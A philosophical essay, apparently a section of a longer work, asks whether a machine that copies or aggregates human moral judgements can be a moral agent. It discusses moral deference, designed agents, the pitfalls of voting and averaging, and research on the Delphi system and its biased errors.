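Autonomy here means self-rule, not the engineering sense in which a drone is autonomous because nobody is steering it. Premise 4 comes from Gudmunsen's definition of moral agency, and most philosophers accept something like premise 3. Gudmunsen is more tentative about premise 2, which depends on what, if anything, is wrong with deferring to others about morality.

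### What is wrong with moral deference

The standard example comes from Alison Hills. Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Her friend is usually reliable, so Eleanor believes her. Suppose she also gives up meat. Many philosophers feel that she has gone about this the wrong way, although nobody would mind if she had taken her friend's word about whether a mushroom was poisonous. They object to moral deference, in which someone treats another person's judgement as settling a moral question, whatever other evidence she has. They do not object to children learning morality from their parents, or to adults asking for advice and then thinking it over.

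The machine may not defer to anybody. The people in its snapshots did not know that anyone would copy them, and many gave no verdict on what they were doing. Gudmunsen replies that deferring is something the follower does, so the person she follows need not know about it, and that people can defer to a gesture or a demonstration. But Eleanor also trusts her friend, whereas the machine may reproduce human conduct without trusting anyone, as a photocopier reproduces a letter without trusting its author. If so, the machine would be further from being responsible than Eleanor is, because it cannot even trust someone.

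Hills thinks that people who defer lack moral understanding, which is a grasp of how moral reasons support moral conclusions. For example, Eleanor, who defers to someone else about eating meat, doesn't know why it is wrong, so she can't tell whether the same reasons count against wearing leather. Semler lists six abilities that Hills associates with understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can work out from the reasons that the act is wrong, and she can supply the right reasons if someone tells her it is wrong. She can also do these last two things in similar cases.

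Gudmunsen argues that lack of understanding is not a problem for the machine, because it responds adequately to moral reasons and must therefore have moral understanding. This does not follow because, as Semler points out, a person could recognise moral reasons, give them weight and act on them by following a moral rulebook without understanding any of it. Gudmunsen also allows that the machine may not understand the reasons it responds to, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it has moral understanding.

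We can test his claim against Hills's list. The machine would often give good explanations, because it can repeat what people in its snapshots said. But suppose it runs a hospital kitchen. At lunch it matches a cook who refused to serve beef, and repeats her explanation that farm animals suffer. At dinner it matches a different cook and serves chicken from a farm where the birds suffer just as much. Eleanor might be inconsistent in the same way, but she could see the problem once somebody pointed it out. The machine cannot apply a reason about cows to chickens unless somebody in its records already has.

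If Hills is right about deference, the machine doesn't grasp the moral reasons that apply to what it does. This problem is more basic than a lack of autonomy, and it casts doubt on whether the machine meets even the condition that Gudmunsen thinks it meets.

Robert Howell and Andreas Mogensen think deference is a problem because the beliefs it produces are not really the person's own. Howell says they may not fit the person's character. If Eleanor refuses a steak out of deference but has never felt uneasy about an abattoir, her refusal shows nothing about how she regards animals. Mogensen says that the beliefs that guide our lives "must give expression to the true self", and that people who rely on moral testimony are inauthentic.

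Gudmunsen bases premise 2 on this view, because he takes authenticity in Mogensen's sense to be the autonomy that responsibility requires. The machine has no values of its own, so nothing it does can express them. But when he defends the machine's responsiveness, he claims that the database is part of the machine. If it is, it is unclear why decisions that come from the database are not the machine's own. He could answer that something can be inside a person without expressing anything about her, like a tune stuck in her head. This is a fair answer, but it also makes it harder to credit the machine with the responsiveness of the people it copies.

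A more serious problem is that inauthentic people are usually responsible for what they do. Suppose Eleanor's friend had told her that it was fine to abandon her elderly dog by the roadside, and Eleanor did it. Her belief would be just as borrowed as her belief about meat, but almost everyone would blame her. She decided to ask and whom to ask, and she could have refused to believe something so cruel. Deferring does not remove a person's responsibility if she could have chosen not to defer. Premise 2 is more plausible if it concerns only agents that, like the machine and unlike Eleanor, can judge a moral question only by deferring.

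Sarah McGrath and Paulina Sliwa think the trouble with moral deference is practical, because it is very hard to identify someone whose moral judgement is better than one's own. Eleanor can check her friend's weather forecasts by looking out of the window, but she has no equally simple way to check whether her friend is right about eating meat. On this view, deferring to a moral expert would not be especially wrong if we could find one.

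Gudmunsen thinks this difficulty does not affect the machine. He argues that because it is "morally blind", any human is an expert by comparison, and it may rely on people as a blind person relies on directions. But a blind pedestrian can choose whom to ask, ask somebody else if the answer sounds odd, and notice when the directions were wrong. The machine copies whoever was in the most similar situation, who may have been a bad judge of what to do. This makes its deference risky, but it doesn't explain why the machine could not be responsible, since people who trust a bad adviser are often to blame for doing so.

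### Learning morality from other people

People also take most of their morality from others. The doctor who falsified the chart learned from her parents not to lie, long before she could have said what was wrong with lying, and she learned at medical school what doctors owe to families. She has probably never examined most of what she was taught. If getting one's moral beliefs from other people ruled out responsibility, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything.

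Philosophers who object to moral deference make an exception for children, with good reason, because children are learning to judge for themselves. A child taught not to lie soon asks whether keeping a birthday present secret is a lie. A few years later she may complain that her parents lie when they tell callers that nobody is at home. She is using what they taught her to criticise them, just as a pupil who has learned arithmetic can catch the teacher's mistakes.

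One way to distinguish learning from deference is to ask what would happen if the teacher took the lesson back. Suppose Eleanor's friend rings a month later and says she was joking. If Eleanor has relied only on her friend's word, she no longer has any reason to avoid meat. If she has since read about farming and thought about it, she will go on avoiding meat and may try to persuade her friend. If the doctor's old professor announced that families had no claim to the truth about a death, the doctor would think something was wrong with him.

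It would be unfair to say that the machine fails this test because it would begin to lie if someone replaced its snapshots with those of liars. The snapshots are inside the machine, and somebody who could rewrite the doctor's memories might make her lie too. A fairer test would leave both intact and check whether they could find fault with something they had already taken from others. The doctor may have learned at work that hospitals must protect their reputations, and she can see that this conflicts with what she believes about patients. The machine could repeat the words of someone who renounced her upbringing, but its next decision would still come from the same records, as with its copied apology.

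Many adults never question the morality they grew up with, and they are still responsible for what they do. This fits the idea that moral agency depends on capacities, which people can have without using them. A man who has always accepted that stealing is wrong can usually explain why to his son, and he can notice if another rule he learned as a boy is hurting people. But the capacity to question what others have taught us can be weak. Gudmunsen thinks that someone whose parents or cult indoctrinated him from birth will probably not be autonomous in much of what he does, and so may not be responsible in general. That seems too strong if he could still recognise cruelty, but his indoctrination is a reason to blame him less.

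Gudmunsen suggests that many other artificial systems also defer, including those trained by reward and correction and, he says less confidently, language models, which learn from human writing. But parents reward and correct their children too, so this way of learning cannot by itself rule out autonomy. A more informative test would be whether a trained system could recognise that one of its trainer's corrections was morally mistaken and work out why.

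### Making a mechanism one's own

Fischer and Ravizza give a more exact account of what makes a way of deciding, or "mechanism", someone's own. In *Responsibility and Control*, they argue that a person makes a mechanism his own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, he must see himself as an agent whose choices affect the world, accept that other people may fairly praise or resent him for how he uses this power, and base this view of himself on appropriate evidence. Most people come to see themselves this way during childhood, as they see the effects of their actions and adults hold them to account. Once a person has taken responsibility for ordinary deliberation, he does not have to do so again each time he deliberates.

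Eleanor could take responsibility in this way even for her habit of deferring to her friend. If she knows that she usually follows her friend's advice, and accepts that others may blame her for the results, then deferring is her own way of deciding. This helps explain why it seems right to blame her for abandoning the dog.

This would be harder for the machine. It might say "I am to blame" because somebody in a snapshot said so, but that person was accepting blame for her own conduct, based on evidence about her own life. To take responsibility, the machine would need to see itself as the source of its actions, and nothing in Gudmunsen's description suggests that it does.

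A drawback of this account is that people seem able to escape responsibility by thinking too well of themselves. A bully who sincerely believes that nobody has any right to resent him has not taken responsibility in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, yet he seems no less blameworthy than other bullies. We could avoid this result by requiring only that a person be able to see himself as a fair target of blame. The bully would probably meet this weaker condition, but the machine still would not unless it could form a view of itself that it had not copied.

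### Whether a designed agent can be responsible

A more sophisticated machine might deliberate for itself and take responsibility for how it did so, but its designers would have given it the tendency to do this. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that robots cannot be responsible, even if engineers give them every capacity a moral agent needs, because engineering an agent's character is too much like manipulating the agent.

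Philosophers test this comparison with imaginary cases. Gudmunsen recounts one by Alfred Mele, in which Ann is a philosopher who loves hard work and her colleague Beth has more varied interests. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he has scientists rewrite Beth's values to match Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and fully approves of doing so, but Mele thinks she is not autonomous, because of how she acquired her new values.

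Another of Mele's cases is closer to design. Diana can predict everything that will happen in a deterministic universe, where earlier events fix all later ones. She assembles a zygote that will grow into a man called Ernie, who thirty years later will deliberate rationally and decide to do exactly what she wanted. In Mele's original version, Diana plans one act, but in a later version she plans everything Ernie ever does.

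Fischer thinks that Beth, the manipulated adult, is not responsible, but that a designed agent like Ernie can be. The scientists overrode values Beth already had, whereas Diana had no existing values to override when she designed Ernie, and his way of deliberating can be his own even though she chose it. Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition therefore does not exclude an agent just because somebody designed it. Harry Frankfurt would count both Beth and Ernie as responsible, because he thinks responsibility depends on what we are, not on how we came to be that way. Derk Pereboom thinks the agent is not responsible, whether the programming took place a few seconds or forty years before the act.

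Anyone who thinks that Ernie is not responsible has to explain how he differs from an ordinary person, who did not choose her genes or upbringing either. Gudmunsen proposes that an agent does not act autonomously if another agent's action is the causal source of what it does. The causal source, an idea he takes from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, is roughly the earlier factor on which an act depends most reliably. If you travel home because you decided to, and would have stayed away had you decided otherwise, the source is normally your decision. Diana's choice is the source of everything Ernie does, whereas an ordinary couple's choice to have a child is not the source of what the child does, because it does not determine which genes she inherits or how she behaves.

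On this view, existing machines are not autonomous, because their behaviour depends most reliably on what their designers did. Gudmunsen thinks designers might avoid this problem by letting artificial agents evolve, so that the source of their behaviour is an evolutionary process and not another agent.

Gudmunsen accepts a surprising consequence of this view. Mele imagines Beth acquiring Ann's values by passing through an electrical field. Gudmunsen says that she would then meet his condition for autonomy, but not if somebody had arranged for the field to be there. Yet Beth would have the same values in both cases, and the same ability to question them. The cases may feel different because, if somebody had arranged the field, we would have another person to blame for what happened to her. But it is hard to see why this should make Beth less able to answer for what she does.

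Eleanor's case is also a problem for Gudmunsen's condition. Her friend's advice seems to be the causal source of her abandoning the dog, since she would have kept it if her friend had told her to. Gudmunsen could reply that the true source is Eleanor's own judgement that her friend was worth listening to. This seems right, but it would mean that Eleanor is responsible because she can assess what others tell her, and a designed agent might be able to do that too.

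Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that design normally excuses a machine, just as covert manipulation excuses a person, because the designers have determined the beliefs and desires behind its choices. But he treats designers' influence as a matter of degree, and allows that a sufficiently abstract design might affect particular choices so little that we could hold the machine responsible for them. Gudmunsen doubts that abstraction would help. Even designers who wanted only to create a free agent would have to decide what it could see, where it could go and how it could think, so he believes they would remain the source of its actions. One of his examples is a designed agent that cannot fly, but people cannot fly either, and this does not make them less responsible for what they do.

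He has since become more permissive, and now argues that designed agents can be responsible according to every mainstream theory of responsibility, although some theories would limit how they could be designed more than others. This is the more plausible view. If designers made a machine that could not question anything they had put into it, there would be good reason not to hold it responsible, but the same would be true if the machine had arisen by accident.

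### How the verdict depends on the definition

Deference is less of an obstacle to moral agency for philosophers who do not require moral agents to be responsible. Eleanor easily meets Christian List's definition, since she judges that eating meat is wrong and stops eating it. The Moral Decision Machine meets it only if repeating someone else's judgement counts as making one.

List and Philip Pettit have separate conditions for holding an agent responsible, and *Beyond Personhood* (2024) outlines how someone might argue that a language model meets them. On this argument, the model faces a morally significant choice between two possible texts, can evaluate which is morally better, and controls which one it produces. The second claim is doubtful because a model may produce one text rather than another for many reasons. Producing the kinder text does not show that it judged kindness to be better.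 List's definition of moral agency also requires this ability to judge, so anyone who applies it to a machine still has to find out whether the machine can judge its own choices.

Semler also separates acting wrongly from being responsible. In her terms, a deontic moral agent is one whose actions can be morally wrong, while a responsible moral agent is one we can hold responsible for them. The artificial moral agent she thinks is possible would respond to moral reasons rather than copy people. It would recognise considerations as moral reasons, weigh them against one another, change its decision when they changed, and understand why they supported what it did.

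The table applies four definitions to the Moral Decision Machine and to a more advanced machine that people designed and taught. The advanced machine can understand moral reasons, act on them, and question or reject what people taught it.

| Definition of a moral agent | The Moral Decision Machine | The advanced machine |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders: can be a source of good or evil, whether or not anyone can blame it | Yes | Yes |
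| List: can judge its own choices and respond to those judgements | Only if a copied judgement counts as its own | Yes |
| Gudmunsen: responds adequately to moral reasons and can be responsible | No, because it depends on deference | Only if its designers are not the source of too many of its actions, on the view in his thesis |
| Semler: can act from moral reasons and be responsible | No, because it lacks moral understanding | Yes, even if it is not conscious |

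None of these verdicts depends on the Moral Decision Machine's occasional terrible mistakes. If its designers removed every bad decision from the database, the machine would still depend entirely on deference and would not understand why its actions were right.

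## What is kept and lost when judgements are combined

The Moral Decision Machine uses one person's judgements at a time. If its best match for a frightened doctor is the night she lied, it lies too, even if a thousand other doctors in the database told the truth. An obvious improvement would be to combine everyone's judgements, so that no single person's mistake could decide the outcome. How well this works depends on how we combine them and on what kinds of mistakes people make. The combined answer can also be inconsistent even when each person's judgements are consistent.

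### Four ways to get one answer from many

Suppose a hospital asks five doctors how many hours it may wait before telling a family that a mistake has killed a patient. Four say 0, 1, 1 and 2. The fifth says 96, because she wants an inquiry to finish first so that the family hears the whole truth.

The hospital could copy whichever doctor had faced the most similar case, as the Moral Decision Machine would. The output would then depend on only one of the five doctors, so strictly speaking this is not aggregation. The hospital could instead hold a vote, take an average, or train a model on many such answers to predict what doctors would say about a new case.

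| Method | Result | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying one matched decision | 0, 1, 2 or 96 hours, depending on the match | One person's whole judgement | Everyone else's judgement |
| Majority vote | Within a day, by four votes to one | Which option more people favour | How far apart people are, and why |
| Averaging | 20 hours | Some effect of every answer | Any guarantee that somebody accepts the result |
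| Training a model to predict judgements | A prediction for a new case | Regularities in people's answers | Reasons that leave no trace in the answers |

The average is the oddest of these results because none of the doctors' reasons support it. Four of them think 20 hours is far too long, and it is too short for the fifth doctor's inquiry.

Training a model on people's judgements is often another form of voting or averaging. A model trained to minimise its squared error tends to predict the average answer, while one trained to pick the likeliest answer tends to choose the most popular one. The main advantage of a model over a direct vote or average is that it can answer questions nobody in the data considered. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List describes a driverless car that learns from thousands of traffic situations, each paired with the morally desirable response. He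 thinks this training may reproduce human moral judgement more easily than written rules would, but that it makes the car's reliability harder to check in advance.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Condorcet's theorem assumes that the judges are competent and independent. They are competent if each has the same probability of being right and it is more than one half. They are independent if whether one judge is right makes no difference to the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, the majority in a group of three or more is more likely to be right than any one judge, and the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of judges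 grows.

If three judges are each right with probability 0.6, the probability that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. There are three ways for exactly two of them to be right, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, which adds 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648. If the judges are more often wrong than right, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right.

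| Probability that each judge is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.648 | About 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | About 0.02 |

The theorem applies to questions that have a correct answer. Someone who thinks moral questions don't have correct answers may still regard voting as a fair way to settle them, but cannot use the theorem to argue that the majority is likely to be right.

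Independence is easy to lose. If all 101 judges repeat what one newspaper says, and the newspaper is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority will be right 60 per cent of the time too.

A shared moral prejudice undermines both of Condorcet's assumptions. Suppose 101 nurses vote on which patients a doctor must see at once, and they all have a milder form of Carol's prejudice against homeless people. Each nurse is right about 98 per cent of other patients but only 40 per cent of homeless ones, who make up 2 per cent of all patients. Within each group of patients, the nurses' errors are independent.

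| Right choices | One nurse | Majority of 101 nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Homeless patients | 40 per cent | About 2 per cent |
| Other patients | 98 per cent | Practically 100 per cent |
| All patients | About 97 per cent | About 98 per cent |

Voting has made the nurses' decisions slightly more accurate overall, but far less accurate for homeless patients. A single nurse would have judged two in five of these patients correctly, while the majority judges only about one in fifty correctly. The nurses are not competent judges of homeless patients, since each is wrong about them more often than right. Their errors are also not independent across all patients, because they tend to be wrong about the same people. A nurse is wrong about roughly 3 per cent of all patients, but when she is wrong about a particular patient, the chance that a second nurse is also wrong about him rises to about 24 per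 cent.

Combining judgements removes errors that few people make and entrenches those that most people make. If a doctor lies to a family but few other doctors would have, a vote among doctors would have rejected the lie. But if most people in a society accept slavery, a vote is more likely to endorse it than a randomly chosen citizen is, and the people best placed to object probably won't be allowed to vote.

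### A voting system for driverless cars

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system that explicitly combines moral judgements. They quote a suggestion by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that such a system might be morally better than any individual, because "idiosyncratic moral mistakes" would cancel out. That is plausible for idiosyncratic mistakes, but not for the nurses' prejudice, which is shared.

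Their example is a driverless car whose brakes have failed. If it keeps going, it will hit a wall and all three people inside, including a child, will die. If it swerves, it will kill a man and his dog who are crossing against the lights. Since ethicists do not agree on principles that would settle such cases, the researchers propose to rely on people's opinions, in four steps:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes, which differ in features such as the number, age, gender and health of the victims.
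2. A program uses each person's comparisons to learn a model of how that person would rank any set of outcomes.
3. The program combines these models into a single summary model.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, it uses the summary model to work out how the voters would rank its options, and applies a voting rule.

The car would resort to this only if there were no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle what to do.

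The comparisons came from Moral Machine, a website that showed its visitors dilemmas of this kind. The data covered 1,303,778 people and 18,254,285 comparisons, or about 14 per person, although the researchers suggest collecting a few dozen from each voter. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Edmond Awad, who worked on both projects, said the original experiment was meant only to describe people's preferences. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they are using the data for a new purpose. But it takes a further argument to show that a car ought to do what the website's visitors preferred.

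In the model the researchers use, each outcome has a typical value, and voters' rankings vary randomly around these values. The probability that a voter prefers one outcome to another depends only on the gap between the two outcomes' typical values. With the amount of variation they assume, a gap of 0.25 gives a 60 per cent chance that a voter prefers the better outcome, and a gap of 1 gives about 84 per cent.

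Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes, a familiar problem that this model seems to solve. The researchers prove that, given a summary model of this kind, a wide class of rules will pick the option with the highest typical value as a winner, though it may be tied with others. A rule is in this class if it treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes an option do worse because voters rank it higher. Many common voting rules meet these conditions.

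This agreement arises partly because the summary model leaves out some of the ways real voters can disagree. Suppose a third of voters rank three outcomes A, B, C, from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. A model that gives each outcome one typical value cannot represent this cycle, because if A's value is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's must be higher than C's. The theorem shows that the rules would agree when applied to the summary, but they might still give different results for the voters' actual preferences.

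Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish social aggregation, which combines different people's judgements, from moral aggregation, which combines the different considerations that bear on a choice. Designers often turn to social aggregation, either openly or by training a language model on human feedback, because people disagree about how to weigh the considerations. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this only moves the moral choices elsewhere, because designers still have to decide whose opinions count, how to record them and which rule to use to combine them.

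They illustrate how much the rule can matter with a system that must decide whether to remove "Napalm Girl", a famous wartime photograph, from a website. The considerations are that the photograph shows a naked child, is in the public domain and is an important historical document. In one version, one consideration favours removing the photograph and one counts against removing it, while two favour leaving it up and one counts against leaving it up. If an option is acceptable whenever at least two considerations favour it, the system must leave the photograph up. If a single consideration against an option rules it out, neither option is acceptable. Similarly, a proposal with 60 per cent support passes under majority rule but fails if the rule requires two thirds.

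This is a good reply to anyone who thinks counting votes is morally neutral. As Baum and Slavkovik acknowledge, it does not show that designers should ignore what people think. They advise stating the assumptions openly so that others can challenge them.

### How consistent people can reach an inconsistent verdict

Voting causes a different problem when people vote on the reasons for a decision as well as on the decision itself. Suppose Helen, Omar and Priya sit on a hospital board that must decide whether the doctor who falsified the chart is to blame for lying. They agree that she is to blame if and only if she could see why she owed the family the truth and was able to act on this that night. They vote separately on each of these two conditions and on whether she is to blame.

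| | Could she see why she owed them the truth? | Was she able to act on it? | Is she to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Priya | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the board's are not. It found that the doctor could see the reason and was able to act on it, which everyone agrees is enough for blame, yet it also found that she is not to blame. If the family asked why, the board could not give an explanation that fitted its own findings. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

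List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem applies to any group of at least two people who judge two independent propositions and a third that is true if and only if both of the others are. No procedure for combining their judgements meets all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of judgements the members might hold, as long as each member's own judgements are complete and consistent.
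- It gives every member equal weight, so it makes no difference who holds which judgements.
- Its verdict on each proposition depends only on what the members think about that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- Its verdicts are complete and consistent.

The board must therefore give something up. It could let Helen decide everything, but then the members would not have equal weight. It could vote only on blame, but then it would have no view about the reasons for its verdict. Or it could vote only on the two reasons and work out the verdict from them. It would then blame the doctor, although two of its three members think she is not to blame. This breaks the third condition, because the verdict on blame would no longer depend on what the members think about blame.

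A group of rational members is therefore not automatically rational. The same is true of a machine that answers each moral question as most people would. Even if it predicted the majority perfectly, and everyone in its data was consistent, it could still give all three of the board's answers. It would then fail to draw a conclusion from reasons it had accepted, a mistake that none of the three board members made. A machine that agrees with most people on every question may therefore respond to reasons less coherently than any of them.

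### Groups as moral agents

Real boards can revise their first votes. On List and Pettit's account, a group can treat its votes as provisional, notice when they conflict and decide which one to give up. For example, Helen might persuade Omar that the doctor was able to tell the truth, or the board might reopen the question of what she could see. In *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, Collins lists committees, compromises, commands and consultation among the ways organisations keep their attitudes coherent.

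A group that does this can end up with a view that none of its members holds. Suppose the board adds a third requirement for blame, that nobody pressed the doctor to lie, and each member thinks a different one of the three requirements is not met. All three members then think she is not to blame. But for each requirement, two of the three think she meets it, so a board that bases its verdict on these votes will blame her.

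List notes that philosophers use such results to argue that some groups are agents in their own right, whose actions we cannot always trace to individuals. He borrows Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987 with the loss of almost two hundred lives. An inquiry found the company sloppy from top to bottom, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List thinks we may be able to hold the company itself responsible in such cases. He accepts that wanting somebody to blame is not enough, since we cannot blame a hurricane. The company must also meet his conditions for responsibility, which are moral agency, knowledge and control. Many companies have ethics committees and compliance departments, and outsiders can challenge their decisions with moral arguments, which makes these companies what Pettit calls "conversable".

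List then compares groups with artificial systems. Both can have goals and act on them without being individual human beings, and he suggests that a group agent is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. If he is right that companies can be moral agents, a machine isn't disqualified just because it isn't human or because its capacities depend on how its parts work together.

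The comparison does not show that any particular machine is a moral agent. List says this is an empirical question and that he is not claiming truly conversable machines already exist. The comparison also does not show that combining many people's judgements produces an agent. List denies that the pedestrians who happen to be on a street at one moment form an agent, and counting their votes would not make them one.

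List also points out that people make up a group, whereas they usually only design or influence a machine. Visitors to the Moral Machine website influence any car that uses their votes, much as the writers of a textbook influence a student who reads it. But they are not part of the car in the way that members are part of a group, and they cannot object when it applies their votes to a case they never imagined.

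Gudmunsen makes a similar point about moral reasons. He imagines a union, United Employees, that protects workers who do not belong to it, on the grounds that they are morally no different from its members. He argues that the union can respond to this reason only because at least one member felt its force and persuaded the others in a debate. He thinks a union of psychopaths could not do this, because none of its members would respond to the reason. The evidence about psychopaths is too mixed to support that claim, but the example works if we imagine members who really cannot treat anyone else's interests as a reason. Present-day machines are like this second union, because none of their parts responds to moral reasons. Gudmunsen thinks a machine could in principle have this capacity itself, but it cannot get the capacity from members, as a group does. Courtenage also treats groups as an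 exception among non-human agents, because they depend on human persons.

Gudmunsen cites Collins in support, but Collins's own argument depends on what a group's members can feel. Collins allows that complex machines might meet List and Pettit's conditions for blame, but denies that present-day machines are blameworthy, because they cannot feel anything like remorse. She thinks groups can, through their members. On her view, a hospital is aware of having done wrong if, for example, its director feels that it has wronged a family, and does so as part of her job and from the hospital's point of view. This will not persuade Semler, or anyone else who thinks a moral agent need not be conscious. Gudmunsen's version of the contrast is harder to dismiss, because it requires only that something in the system can respond to moral reasons.

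List replies that it does not matter how an agent comes to be open to moral argument. A company may get this openness from its members, but a machine might get it in some other way. This is a fair answer to the claim that a machine could never be a moral agent. But a defender of a particular machine still has to say what the other way is, and counting votes does not seem to be one. When the hospital board sees its three verdicts side by side, Priya can point out that they conflict and ask the others to think again. A program that only counted the votes would report all three verdicts and stop. Programmers could add a check for consistency and a rule that the verdicts on the reasons always override the verdict on blame. But the program would follow this rule even when one of the votes about the reasons was mistaken, because finding that mistake would mean reconsidering what the doctor could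 see and do that night.

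## How systems trained on many people's moral judgements perform

Researchers have trained systems on people's moral judgements and measured how often the systems go wrong, though nobody has built the Moral Decision Machine. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi, the best-known early example of such a system. A user types in a situation, and Delphi returns a short verdict, such as "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". The public sent the online demonstration more than four million queries.

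### How Delphi works

The method comes from John Rawls, who suggested in 1951 that a philosopher could ask many people about many moral situations, look for patterns in their judgements, and extend those patterns to new cases. Delphi automates the search for patterns. Jiang and colleagues preferred this to programming moral rules, partly because AI systems had trouble applying abstract rules to complicated situations. They also pointed out that people do not agree on the rules, so scientists who chose them would be imposing their own values.

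Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains about 1.7 million judgements. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers assembled it from four existing datasets, the largest of which supplied about 1.5 million examples. The bank contains fewer separate human opinions than judgements, because the researchers used software to generate some judgements from others. For example, from a person's statement that it is kind to protect the feelings of others, the software produced the statement that it is rude to do so and an answer rejecting it. The people who made the original judgements were mostly educated, white Americans.

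The researchers built Delphi from a language model that could already answer common-sense questions, since judging whether to let a child push a coin into a socket requires knowing about electricity. They then trained it to match the answers in the Norm Bank as closely as possible. On examples it had not seen, Delphi was right 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, an early general-purpose language model, and 79.5 per cent for GPT-4. Developers have long since replaced both GPT models.

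Three crowdworkers judged each of 1,000 answers from Delphi, and an answer counted as right if a majority found it plausible. The score therefore measures how well Delphi predicts what such people will accept, and answers reflecting a prejudice they all shared would not lower it.

Delphi's responses to changes in a situation are better evidence that it tracks something of moral importance. Its verdict on killing a bear was "it's wrong", on killing a bear to save a child "it's okay", and on killing a bear to please a child "it's wrong" again. The researchers wrote 259 situations with varying amounts of context. When they added context to a simple situation, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5 per cent of cases it also moved by the same amount. The Moral Decision Machine would have needed a snapshot of somebody in each of the bear situations, but Delphi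 can combine what it has learned about bears, children and killing.

### Delphi's mistakes

Jiang and colleagues admit that Delphi sometimes makes mistakes that people rarely make, such as on the query "performing genocide if it creates jobs". Anyone who understands what genocide is can see that jobs could not justify it, so if a person got this wrong, we would wonder whether he had understood the question. The doctor's lie is easier to reconcile with her knowing better, because she was frightened. Nothing like fear interferes with Delphi. It seems more likely that a phrase with good associations can shift its verdict, largely regardless of what the phrase is offered to justify.

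Delphi's mistakes about human rights have a clearer pattern. The researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted a failure whenever Delphi disagreed with one. It failed on only 1.3 per cent of all the statements, but on about 6 per cent of those that described people by wealth or class, including poor and homeless people. It never failed when the statement described people by gender or sexual orientation. Scattered lapses would have produced roughly similar failure rates for every group, so Delphi's errors resemble those of Carol, the nurse who was right about everyone except her homeless patients.

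Some of these failures may be due to ambiguous wording. "Poor people have the right to own property" could be read as a claim about the world as it is, which is false in some places. When the researchers changed the wording to say that people should have each right, the failure rate fell to 0.2 per cent. But some disagreements about homeless people and people from North Korea remained, which ambiguity does not explain.

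Other mistakes look more like ignorance. Delphi labelled eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive. An American who had never been to India might make the same mistake and still know that one should avoid giving offence.

The researchers tried two ways to reduce Delphi's errors. In the first, they had people correct its answers to 78,131 selected queries from the public, then trained a new version with the corrections. The new version failed on 0.7 per cent of the original human-rights statements, down from 1.3 per cent. In the second, they combined Delphi's verdicts with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". The combined program breaks a situation into parts, collects verdicts on the parts, and looks for the conclusion that conflicts least with them. It did 3.7 per cent better on morally charged trick questions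 and 2.0 per cent worse on the Norm Bank.

Both repairs helped. Delphi generalised from its corrections to some extent, since the human-rights statements were not among the queries people had corrected. But people had to notice the mistakes and decide what to do about them.

### Whether Delphi makes moral judgements or only predicts them

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected that averaging people's moral judgements does not make the result correct. They compared Delphi with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close. A scale could confirm the ox's single weight, but they think moral questions have no single answer that can be checked this way. They also pointed out that most people in parts of Europe may be prejudiced against Roma, and a model trained on the majority's judgements could reproduce that prejudice.

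The example about Roma is more convincing than the one about the ox. If moral questions had no correct answers, it would be hard to say what the majority was wrong about. The objection depends only on the weaker claim that majorities can be badly mistaken, and someone who believes in moral truth can accept that. It also applies whether a model strictly averages people's judgements or, like Delphi, learns which verdict is most likely.

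In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) extend the criticism to all such systems. They argue that people work out what is right by debating and dissenting, and that a model which turns existing opinions into verdicts leaves no room for this. They call the result "populism without democracy". For example, a model built this way when slavery had wide support could not have contributed to the campaign against it.

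Jiang and colleagues answer criticism of this kind by saying that Delphi predicts what people would say and does not prescribe moral truth. They say that they do not necessarily endorse the judgements in the Norm Bank, and that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" to everyday decisions. They also agree that crowdworkers can share prejudices, and they offer their two repairs as first steps towards Rawls's later view that principles of justice should sometimes override common opinion.

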